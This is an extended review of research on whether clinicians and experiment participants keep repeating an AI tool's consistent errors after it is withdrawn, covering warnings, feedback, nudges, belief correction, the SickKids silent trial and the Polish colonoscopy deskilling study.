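No known experiment has had practising clinicians read real cases with an AI that was wrong about one kind of finding, then read new cases without it, and compared them with a group never exposed to the AI. This is true for radiology, pathology and dermatology, and for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The colonoscopy study usually cited for figures on deskilling, which Bloomberg's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) also describes, found a general fall in detection but doesn't show doctors repeating the AI's errors.

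Many similar studies don't answer this question because participants assessed each case without AI before assessing it with AI, and were not tested again after the AI was withdrawn. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with deliberately wrong AI results on 12 of them. The only session without AI came first. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* classified each of 24 cases alone and then again with advice, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7%.

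Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the model's advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it didn't. These results make it plausible that physicians would keep making a model's errors after it is withdrawn, but comparing unaided and assisted answers can't show whether they do.

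Other researchers use a crossover design, in which every clinician reads cases both with and without the AI, with a break in between. The *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found this design in 12 studies, 41% of those it covered, with breaks of between a few hours and two months. The break is meant to make readers forget the individual cases, but it may not make them forget a habit learned from the AI. According to the review, readers' diagnostic criteria may also change over a long break. When a clinician has the AI first, the later unaided reading is in effect a test after withdrawal, although researchers normally treat it as a baseline unaffected by the AI.

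*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* is the study of practising radiologists that comes closest to testing this question. (CAD, or computer-aided detection, is software that marks suspicious spots on an image.) Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with marks that the researchers had drawn to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At least two weeks later, they read the same X-rays without the marks. This order suits the question, but the study had no comparison group that read the X-rays without marks first. If a radiologist wrongly reported the same spot in both sessions, nobody could tell whether the earlier mark caused the second error or the spot simply looked suspicious.

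Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine readers, six of them fully qualified specialists, on a more useful kind of error, false alarms, which the AI raised on ten brain scans. Readers saw one set of scans with the AI and another without it, then reread both sets an average of 45 days later. They therefore saw some of the false alarms first and later read the same scans without the AI. But every reader used the AI in the first session, so this study also lacks a never-exposed group, and ten scans are very few for detecting a lasting habit.

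A pathology experiment shows how the usual analysis could miss retained error altogether. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so the matches alone don't show heavy automation bias. Only 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

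The AI may have caused more than the 12 errors usually attributed to it, because the other 81, counted as the pathologists' own, could include errors retained from the AI. The researchers randomly chose which group would use the AI first, and that group made its unaided diagnoses four weeks after seeing the AI's wrong answers on the same cases. Sorting the unaided errors by which reading came first would be a simple test for retained errors. The group that worked without the AI first had not yet used it in the experiment, so its unaided errors provide a fair baseline. If the group that had the AI first later made more of the AI's errors on the same cases, that would be evidence that practising specialists retain such errors, though a comparison of only eight pathologists could detect only a large effect.

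## Attempts to prevent retained errors

A hospital could try to prevent retained errors before clinicians start using a tool, while they are using it, or after it is withdrawn. Researchers have focused almost entirely on the first two periods. A short warning that the AI makes mistakes has the most evidence behind it and is also the cheapest remedy.

### Warnings before use

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested two kinds of warning on the tissue-image task, in which the AI is always wrong about one mix of dark and light cells.

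Experiment 1 used a numerical warning. Of 175 students, 64 read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent and approximate the true error rate of 16.7%. Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, used a general warning instead. All volunteers read that AI can help to reduce human error, and the warned volunteers also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can give wrong recommendations.

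The table gives error rates on the images that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and warning | Warned, with the AI | Warned, after it | Unwarned, with the AI | Unwarned, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 29% | 19% |
| 2, general, AI gave false positives | 15% | 14% | 35% | 31% |
| 2, general, AI gave false negatives | 19% | 13% | 24% | 24% |
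| 3, general | 32% | 15% | 35% | 24% |

Warned users did better in every row, but the rows differ in how much they prove.

In Experiment 1, unwarned students followed the bad advice more and more as the AI phase went on, while the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious throughout. After the AI was off, the gap between 7% and 19% was not statistically significant. The test was strict because Vicente and Matute corrected for all 36 possible pairings of three groups and three blocks of images. They had predicted this difference in advance, and without the correction, the p-value calculated from the published averages and spreads is about .02, which is reasonable but not strong evidence. It is also unclear whether the 7% includes any retained error, because Experiment 1 had no group that never had the AI, and such groups in other experiments got between 1% and 13% of these images wrong.

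The researchers also recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker. The "80% correct" group's error rate fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Oddly, these students were the most suspicious of the AI, guessing that 35% of its recommendations had been wrong, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 22% among students who had read nothing.

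Experiment 2 gives the clearest evidence in favor of warnings. Warned users made significantly fewer errors than unwarned users across the two phases together (p = .005), and the uncorrected p-value for the unaided phase alone is about .002. Error rates hardly fell in either group when the AI was turned off, so the warning seems to have worked by making users less likely to adopt the error in the first place. Warned users still got 13% to 14% of the affected images wrong on their own, whereas never-exposed people in other experiments got 3% to 6% of the same kind of image wrong.

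### How much error a warning leaves behind

Only Experiment 3 included people who never had the AI, and its results are harder to interpret than the paper's abstract suggests. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was withdrawn, warned users got 15% of the affected images wrong, compared with 24% for unwarned users and 6% for people who never had the AI. Retained error was therefore 9 percentage points with the warning and 18 without it. The retained share was (15 − 6) ÷ (32 − 4), or about 32%, for warned users and 58% for unwarned users.

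Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning worked, because unwarned users differed significantly from the never-exposed group and warned users did not. But warned users did not differ significantly from unwarned users either, so the same reasoning could equally support the conclusion that the warning did nothing. The figure for warned users, 15%, is halfway between the 6% for the never-exposed group and the 24% for unwarned users. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between warned users and the never-exposed group has a p-value of about .04, so warned users probably still retained some error.

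The experiment was too small to settle the question. It would have needed about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between warned and unwarned users, but the groups had 81 and 84.

The three experiments are more convincing together than separately. In the unaided phase, the warned groups made the AI's error less often, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points (counting only the "20% wrong" group in the first experiment). The weighted average is about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

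Warnings removed roughly half of the retained error, so the title's claim that they *mitigate* the acquisition of bias is fair, at least for this task. The paper's discussion also says that the general warning given to participants in Experiment 2 "prevented them from learning and replicating AI bias", a stronger claim that the results don't support.

There is also no good evidence that warnings stop generalisation. On the evenly split images, which the AI had never labelled, the "20% wrong" group chose the answer favoured by the AI's errors 45% of the time, compared with 54% for the uninformed group. In Experiment 2, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without. Both rates were lower with the warning, but neither difference was significant, and the groups were too small to distinguish a modest reduction from none.

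Warned users had much the same error rates as unwarned users on the correctly labelled images, so the warning did not make them reject good advice along with the bad. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can classify nearly all of these images without help and so lose little by ignoring the AI. On a hard scan, a clinician who distrusts a sound tool may miss something. Vicente and Matute raise this risk, citing an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

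The effect of a warning also has to last much longer in a hospital. The online participants finished within minutes of reading theirs, while a radiologist may use a tool for a year after the training session that mentioned its limits. Many clinicians have already had some such warning. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students who knew that the prescribing alerts were occasionally wrong but still followed the false ones.

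### Feedback on each answer

A general warning doesn't identify which advice to distrust. Telling people after each case whether the AI was right would give them that information.

In a second paper under the title *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tried to prevent retained errors among 289 medical students working on a simulated diagnostic task. Some students received only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All of them then diagnosed 70 cases without the AI. In 40 of these, the diagnosis depended on criteria the students knew. In the other 30, it depended on a hidden criterion that they could only have learned during the study.

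Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data for the 221 students in the three AI groups.

| Unaided cases | Advice only | Advice with confidence | Advice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30) | 48.0% correct | 46.2% correct | 55.8% correct |
| Known criteria (40) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All (70) | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, the feedback group scored 7.8 points higher than the advice-only group (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points higher than the group that saw the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente think this is because the students learned the hidden criterion and carried it over to their own decisions.

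A simpler explanation is that feedback made students readier to answer "positive" when in doubt. The correct answer to all 30 hidden-criterion cases was "positive", so this would have raised their scores on those cases even if they had learned nothing about the criterion. Compared with the advice-only group, the feedback group got about 2.3 more hidden-criterion cases right but about 1.6 fewer known-criteria cases, which fits this explanation. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, the data can't show whether feedback improved the students' ability to tell cases apart, shifted their readiness to say "positive", or both. Including some hidden-criterion cases with the answer "negative" would have helped to separate the two effects.

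If a tool has been labelling healthy tissue as diseased, its former users need to become less ready to answer "positive". Feedback that made them more ready to do so would make the retained error worse, but would appear to improve diagnosis if they were tested only on positive cases.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers assigned students by month of birth rather than at random. This probably didn't bias the result, which hardly changed after adjusting for students' scores on ten cases they took beforehand. A bigger limitation is that the reanalysis measures how often students were right, not how often they repeated a mistake that the AI had made consistently. Whether feedback reduces retained error therefore remains unknown.

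Such feedback would be hard to provide in most hospitals. The students learned immediately, every time, whether the AI's answer was correct. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw only whether their patients recovered, and after 60 patients they still believed the AI's false labels.

### Nudges during use

Another approach is to flag doubtful advice as it appears. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians who already had some training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases.

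Half of the trial's design resembles the warnings above, in that physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on averaged evaluations from three other language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in rated the diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

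The trial measured only decisions made with the model available, and whether a nudge reduces errors during use is a poor guide to whether it reduces them after withdrawal. A nudge that works during use might also reduce retained errors, since clinicians can't retain an error they never picked up, and Experiment 2 on warnings is consistent with this. In Experiment 3, however, warned and unwarned users followed the AI's bad advice almost equally often, and a gap opened between them only afterwards.

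The traffic light would also normally be withdrawn along with the tool, so a physician who had learned to wait for a red light would have nothing to replace it. And it can flag an error only if the other models detect it. If they all make the same systematic error as the tool, perhaps because they were trained on similar data, the light would be green and clinicians would get no warning.

### Remedies after withdrawal

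No known experiment has tested a remedy applied at or after withdrawal. None has compared the later decisions of former users told exactly which advice was wrong with those of former users told only that the tool was off, or measured whether retraining former users on the affected cases removes the error. In the tissue-image experiments, participants learned that the AI was off, but not that it had been wrong about one kind of image.

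This gap is surprising because, once a tool has been recalled, a hospital can no longer warn its radiologists before they start using it. Often its only option is to tell them about the error afterward, which would also cost very little.

An announcement may not be enough. Research on corrected misinformation has found that people often go on using a claim after learning that it was false. Knowing the right rule doesn't always protect people either. In a 2023 study, many people who had just classified 40 tissue images almost perfectly on their own still followed the AI once it was turned on. A refresher course after withdrawal might work better because the AI would no longer be there to contradict it, but this is a guess.

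Corbett and Tangen (2026) found more encouraging results in a study only distantly related to this question. They recruited 375 people who strongly held a misconception about psychology. One group talked with an AI that addressed each person's misconception, another read an accurate textbook passage that didn't name the misconception, and a third chatted with an AI about something neutral. Everyone rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

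In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, belief immediately afterwards was about 37 points lower in the group that had the corrective conversation than in the neutral group, and about 10 points lower than in the textbook group. After two months, the gaps were 21 and 8 points. The first gap shrank mostly because belief in the neutral group fell by about 10 points without any correction, while belief in the corrected group rose by only 6 points. So the effect of correcting a specific mistake can last for at least two months, and it may be larger than the effect of giving accurate information without naming the mistake.

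Those people could state their belief, and the correction gave them reasons to drop it. A radiologist who has become slightly too suspicious of calcified arteries may not know it. Telling the radiologist that the tool was wrong about these arteries might change what they say about calcium more than how they read the next mammogram.

An experiment with existing materials could test ways to prevent retained errors. After participants had used a faulty AI, researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first group would learn only that the AI had been switched off. The second would also learn which images it had got wrong and in which direction. The third would classify a set of those images with the right answers shown. A group that had never used the AI would provide the baseline. Detecting whether a method halved the retained error would take about 170 people per group,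 which is feasible online but not with radiologists.

The test images should include more than the pattern the AI got wrong. Evenly split images would show whether the remedy also stops people from generalising the error, which a notice about one pattern could easily fail to do. Images just on the other side of the dividing line would show whether people overcorrect, clearing diseased samples because they have learned that the AI called too many samples diseased. Retesting some weeks later would show whether the correction had worn off.

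Even a remedy that passed such a test would depend on someone knowing what the tool had got wrong. After a recall, the manufacturer can usually identify the error. When a hospital drops a tool because its contract has expired, the hospital may have to find the error itself before it can correct any clinicians.

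## Why the errors continue, and for how long

Errors could continue after an AI is withdrawn for at least three reasons, and each would call for a different response from a hospital.

People may have learned a new decision criterion, the amount of evidence at which a person switches from one diagnosis to the other. In the tissue-image task, the evidence is the share of dark cells and the correct criterion is 50%. Someone who has seen the AI call images with 40% dark cells diseased might start saying "diseased" at 38% without noticing the change. Vicente and colleagues think that seeing images paired with labels was enough to teach students such a criterion, even though the AI never explained its answers.

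The errors may also have continued because participants who had relied on the AI needed time to start examining the images carefully again, as Vicente and Matute suggested in 2023.

Finally, people may go on believing what the AI told them because nobody has said that it was false.

| Explanation | Errors as unaided work goes on | Errors on similar images | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New criterion | Steady | In the AI's direction, and rarer on clearer images | Feedback or retraining |
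| Slow return to careful judgement | Falling | In both directions | Time, or a reminder to look carefully |
| Uncorrected belief | Steady | Depends on how general the belief is | Learning what the AI got wrong |

### Evidence for a learned criterion

In Experiment 3 of 2023, the errors were almost all in one direction, whereas carelessness should make people mistake mostly dark images for light ones about as often as the reverse. After the AI was off, its former users misclassified 33% of the 40/60 images but only 1% of the 60/40 images. They also misclassified 5% of the 30/70 images and 0% of the 70/30 images. The AI had labelled the 30/70 images correctly, and people who worked alone first made almost no errors on them. The AI's error had therefore spread to clearer images on the same side of the dividing line, as it would if some people had moved their criterion a long way. But a handful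 of participants could account for the 5%.

Careless people would be guessing on evenly split images, but 76% of the former users' answers in the student experiment went the AI's way. Carelessness also can't explain why, on the hard images the AI had labelled correctly in the last experiment of 2026, former users made fewer errors (6%) than people who had never had the AI (13%). A shifted criterion would produce both more errors on one side of the line and fewer on the other.

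If people were slow to return to careful judgement, their errors should also have become rarer as they kept working alone. Experiment 3 in Vicente and Matute (2023) allows a rough check because its unaided phase had ten 40/60 images. The error rate did not differ significantly between the first five and the last five. The test could have missed a modest fall, and it can't rule out a recovery that takes hours.

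The size of the fall in errors when the AI is switched off is a limited guide to whether people have learned from it. Vicente and Matute took the small fall in Experiment 3 (from 37% to 33%) as support for learning, but the larger fall in Experiment 2 (from 35% to 18%) doesn't count against it. While the AI is on, some people make errors by copying its label, and others because they have changed how they judge the image. Switching it off stops the copying at once but leaves the changed judgement in place. On this account, about half of the errors in Experiment 2 were copied and few of those in Experiment 3 were, though it is unclear why the experiments differed so much.

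### Did everyone shift by the same amount?

The student data allow a stricter test of the criterion explanation. The test assumes that people slightly misjudge how dark each image is, that these misjudgements are normally distributed, and that people answer "diseased" whenever an image looks darker than their criterion. The share of "diseased" answers then gives the image's distance from the criterion in standard deviations of the misjudgements. On this normal scale, a rate of 50% corresponds to 0, 16% to about −1 and 1% to about −2.33.

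If using the AI moved every student's criterion by the same amount, the gap between former users and the never-exposed group should be the same for every kind of image.

| Images | Former users | Never-exposed group | Same rates on the normal scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60, classified the AI's way | 26% | 1% | −0.643 and −2.326 | 1.68 |
| Evenly split, classified the AI's way | 76% | 39% | 0.706 and −0.279 | 0.99 |

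The gaps differ widely. A uniform shift of 0.99 would have given former users an error rate of only 9% on the 40/60 images, and one of 1.68 would have led them to classify 92% of the evenly split images the AI's way.

This doesn't refute the criterion explanation, because the larger gap depends on a rate very close to zero. The never-exposed students gave 215 answers on 40/60 images, so their 1% error rate is two or three errors. On the normal scale, 1% and 5% are as far apart as 39% and 66%. With eight or nine more wrong answers, the never-exposed students would have had a 5% error rate, as the online volunteers did in 2023, and the larger gap would have been 1.00, the same as the other.

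The mismatch could also arise because only some students adopted the AI's rule. Suppose 65% of the former users moved their criterion by 2.07 and the other 35% didn't move theirs. Those who moved would get 40% of the 40/60 images wrong and classify 96% of the evenly split images the AI's way. Averaging the two groups would give the observed 26% and 76%. A model with two adjustable numbers can easily match two results, so this match isn't evidence that the split was 65 to 35. It only shows that averaging over different people can make a real shift of criterion look inconsistent.

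More than a quarter of the students must have shifted slightly toward the AI's answers, enough to change how they classified an evenly split image but not a 40/60 one. If a quarter had adopted the AI's answer for every unclear image and the rest had ignored it, the students would have classified only about 54% of the evenly split images as the AI did, which fits the results badly.

The 2023 data give some independent support for a mixture. In Experiment 2, former users' error rates had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. It would have been about 17 points if everyone had had the same 18% chance of error on each of the five images, and about 38 if some people had made the error every time and everyone else never had. The gaps on the normal scale were also unequal in the same direction, at 0.73 for the 40/60 images and 0.38 for the evenly split ones. The never-exposed group's 5% error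 rate in that experiment is less extreme, so rates near zero may not fully explain the mismatch, but a difference of this size could also be chance.

### The belief that nobody corrected

Psychologists have studied uncorrected and corrected beliefs mainly with news stories. In a typical experiment, people read that a waterworks closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against the company. Many still blame the company. This is called the continued influence effect, and, like retained error, researchers measure it against people who never had the false information. A correction usually reduces reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*. The effect can occur even in people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing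 the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

The two main accounts of why this happens are that people may not fully revise their overall picture of the event, or that they may keep both the claim and the correction in memory but recall only the claim when making a judgement. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a test of these accounts on 435 people, using the waterworks story. The claim and the correction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some readers learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others only afterwards.

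Credible sources had more influence, both when they made the claim and when they retracted it, but only if readers knew beforehand that the sources were credible. Learning later that a source was unreliable made no difference, although readers still had time to take it into account. Hey and colleagues conclude that the false claim persists mainly because people build it into their picture of the event as they read and then revise that picture incompletely. This account alone does not explain all of their results.

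If diagnosis works the same way, telling clinicians after withdrawal that a tool was generally unreliable would do little, and warning them before they used it would do more. That would be consistent with the experiments on warnings. But reading a mammogram is very different from reading a story about a waterworks. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains that a correction with no alternative cause leaves part of the story unexplained, so people fall back on the old claim. Participants in the tissue-image task, however, had no such gap in their understanding, because they had known the correct rule from the start.

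The tissue-image experiments can't show whether an uncorrected belief kept the errors going, because nobody told the participants which labels had been wrong. Many noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this is a much weaker correction than learning that it was wrong about the 40/60 images.

The belief and criterion explanations may be compatible. Someone who believes that "mixed-looking samples are usually diseased" will make the same errors as someone whose criterion has moved, including on evenly split images. But the person with the belief could state it, and a notice about the error would contradict it directly. Someone whose criterion has moved might read the same notice, agree with it and keep making the errors.

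### How much of the error remains

The retained share was about 74% for the students and 45% for the online volunteers in Experiment 2 of 2023. Both figures are rough, because chance could move the students' 26% rate by about nine points either way and the volunteers' 18% rate by about six. Changing only those two rates gives a retained share of anywhere from 47% to 100% for the students and from 24% to 66% for the volunteers. These ranges overlap, and they would change somewhat if they also allowed for chance in the other three rates used to calculate each share.

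The share also depends on the scale. It is higher on the normal scale than in percentage points, at about 87% for the students and 62% for the volunteers. Percentage points are closer to what matters for patients, and the normal scale is closer to how far people's judgement has moved, so neither is the one correct scale.

A retained share of 74% could also mean that some clinicians kept all of the error and others none, rather than that each kept about three quarters of it. A hospital would need to retrain the whole department if everyone had kept part of the error, but if only some clinicians had, it would first need to find them.

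Finally, all of these figures come from the minutes after the tool was switched off, and there is no reason to expect the share to be the same a week later.

### Residual human states

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues proposed a general way to describe what people carry away from using an AI, which they call a residual human state. It could be a skill, a bias, a habit of relying on advice or several of these at once. Their central formula, in slightly simpler notation, is:

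ΔX(A, B; t) = X(A, t) − X(B, t)

X is whatever the researcher wants to know about a person, such as their error rate on 40/60 images. A and B are two histories, such as doing 60 images with the AI and doing the same 60 alone, and t is the time since the AI was last used. The residual effect is the difference in X between the two histories at time t. For the students, just after the AI was switched off, it was 26 − 1 = 25 percentage points. Retained error is one kind of residual effect, in which X is an error of the kind the tool makes and B is a history without the tool.

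The formula is simple, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already use this kind of comparison to study cause and effect. It is useful because anyone who fills it in must name a comparison group and a time, but it doesn't explain why errors persist or predict how long they will last.

The time of measurement matters because retained error is the difference between two error rates, and both can change. Suppose that six months after a hospital withdraws its mammography tool, its radiologists call calcified arteries suspicious in 20% of cases, against 5% at a similar hospital that never had the tool. A year later, the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 8. The former users might have improved, from 20% to 13%. But they might equally still be at 20% while the other hospital has got worse, from 5% to 12%, in which case the retained error has nearly halved even though the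 former users have unlearned nothing.

In Corbett and Tangen's study of misconceptions about psychology, the gap in belief between people who had a corrective conversation and people who had a neutral one shrank by over 40% in two months, which made the correction appear to wear off. But a reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that about 62% of the shrinkage came from a fall in belief in the neutral group, which had received no correction.

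Even that percentage is uncertain. A fifth of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, compared with 12% of the corrected group. If the neutral dropouts held their misconceptions more strongly than the analysis assumed, the neutral group's share of the change could be as low as 39%. Some of the neutral group's fall may also be a statistical artefact, because the researchers selected each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when measured again.

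The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Corbett and Tangen concluded in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* that the effects of the AI conversation and a textbook passage had converged by two months. But in the reanalysis, belief rose slightly in both groups, and the change in the gap between them was well within what chance could produce. The conversation's advantage over the textbook group therefore hardly shrank, although its advantage over the neutral group shrank a great deal.

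Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also stress that people's performance with an AI does not show how well they will perform without it. Their example is a study by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes. An AI tutor raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100, but on an unaided exam minutes later, its users' scores were not detectably different from those of students who had never had it. Likewise, a hospital can't use how often its clinicians follow a tool's bad advice to predict how much of the error they will retain after the tool is withdrawn.

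### How long the effects last

The studies that have tracked an AI's effects on people for longest measured beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Together with Corbett and Tangen's results, this shows that a single session with an AI can change what people think for at least two months.

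A diagnostic error may not last as long. In both studies, the AI argued against a belief that people could put into words, and people may remember a good argument. The AI in the tissue-image task only labeled pictures. A criterion people learned from those labels might fade quickly, or it might last longer because they never notice it and so never question it.

No known study has tested whether people keep making an AI tool's diagnostic errors beyond the session in which they picked them up. The closest experiment, by Baltay and colleagues, found no detectable carry-over after 28 days, but it measured overall accuracy, and its AI made no consistent error that people could have picked up. A better study would retest former users and an unexposed group after a day, a week and a month, and report both groups' error rates each time as well as the gap between them.

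How long the errors should last depends on why they continue. If people are only slow to return to careful judgement, the errors should be gone by the next day. If they have learned a new criterion, time alone may not help, because nothing in the work itself shows them that they are wrong. Feedback could correct them, but in medicine it may be slow. A radiologist who has learned from a tool to overlook one kind of cancer may not find out until the patient's next screening, a year or more later.

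## What has been observed in clinical practice

Experiments on retained errors have lasted minutes, but clinicians use a tool for months or years, and their decisions leave records. So far, researchers have mostly used those records to study whether skills decline or good habits fade, not whether clinicians keep repeating a tool's mistakes.

### A clinician who learned to predict a model

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), leads a clinic that sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine that doesn't drain properly. She reads their ultrasounds and also oversees an AI model that predicts each case's severity from the images. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she gradually found she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound.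 Over three years, the share of children sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

The model was in a silent trial at the time, meaning that it analysed new patients' images but did not inform anyone's care. Rickard can't have been following its advice, because it wasn't giving any. Jethro Kwong and colleagues, who published the case in the journal NEJM AI in 2024, call what happened induced belief revision and distinguish two forms of it:

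- Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the data for a model. The clinician develops an unconscious intuition from the cases themselves.
- Model-induced belief revision comes from repeatedly seeing what goes into a model and what comes out. The clinician starts to anticipate its answers on new cases.

A clinician who sees a model's outputs can learn its mistakes and may keep making them after the tool is withdrawn. A clinician who only labels data can't learn mistakes from the model, but if the labels are consistently wrong, both may pick up the same error. A hospital that later found them making the same mistake could wrongly conclude that one had learned it from the other.

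SickKids attributes the fall in scans to Rickard's exposure to the model and reports no other change in her practice. One clinician's case can't establish the cause, because three years of reading ultrasounds almost daily might make anyone more selective about scans, and there was no comparison with a similar clinician who had worked without the model. Rickard found she could predict the model, which is better evidence that she learned from it than the referral rate is. The case does show that a clinician can absorb a model's way of judging images without receiving its advice.

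The team judged the change beneficial because fewer children had an invasive test. That is true only if the children who skipped the scan had no undetected obstructions, and SickKids gives no figure for this. The team also recognises that the same process could make care worse, and suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

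*The silent trial* describes testing a hydronephrosis model without showing clinicians its predictions. It reports that the model had done well in development but at first did no better than chance on new patients. The researchers traced the problem to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format, and the model performed well again after corrections. A clinician who had learned to anticipate the early version's predictions would have learned from a model that didn't work.

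Nobody withdrew a tool in the SickKids case, so it is evidence about how a model's judgement comes to influence a clinician's decisions, not how long that influence lasts. It also complicates any later comparison, because a clinician who has watched a model during a silent trial can no longer be counted as never exposed, even if the model never advised anyone according to hospital records.

### Unaided colonoscopy after AI arrived

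The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than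 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Only four endoscopists found adenomas more often than before.

The study had no comparison centre without AI. This is a serious weakness because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas, even after adjusting for age and sex. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on inspection times.

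The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI typically raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients had changed. The study can't establish which.

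Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back towards the average. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

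The fall may matter less for patients than it first appears. Doctors continued to find about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations. If doctors became less vigilant, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful change.

### What the critics and the researchers disagree about

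Two letters in the same journal accepted the finding but drew different lessons from it. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have reallocated their skills rather than lost them. An endoscopist who can rely on software to spot growths might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. But the Polish patients behind the finding were examined without the software, so the change would still have been a loss for them, even if it helps when the software is in use.

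In the other letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about how endoscopists visually search the bowel, citing an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal bowel lining for a growth. They also note that Budzyń and colleagues left sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth, out of the detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

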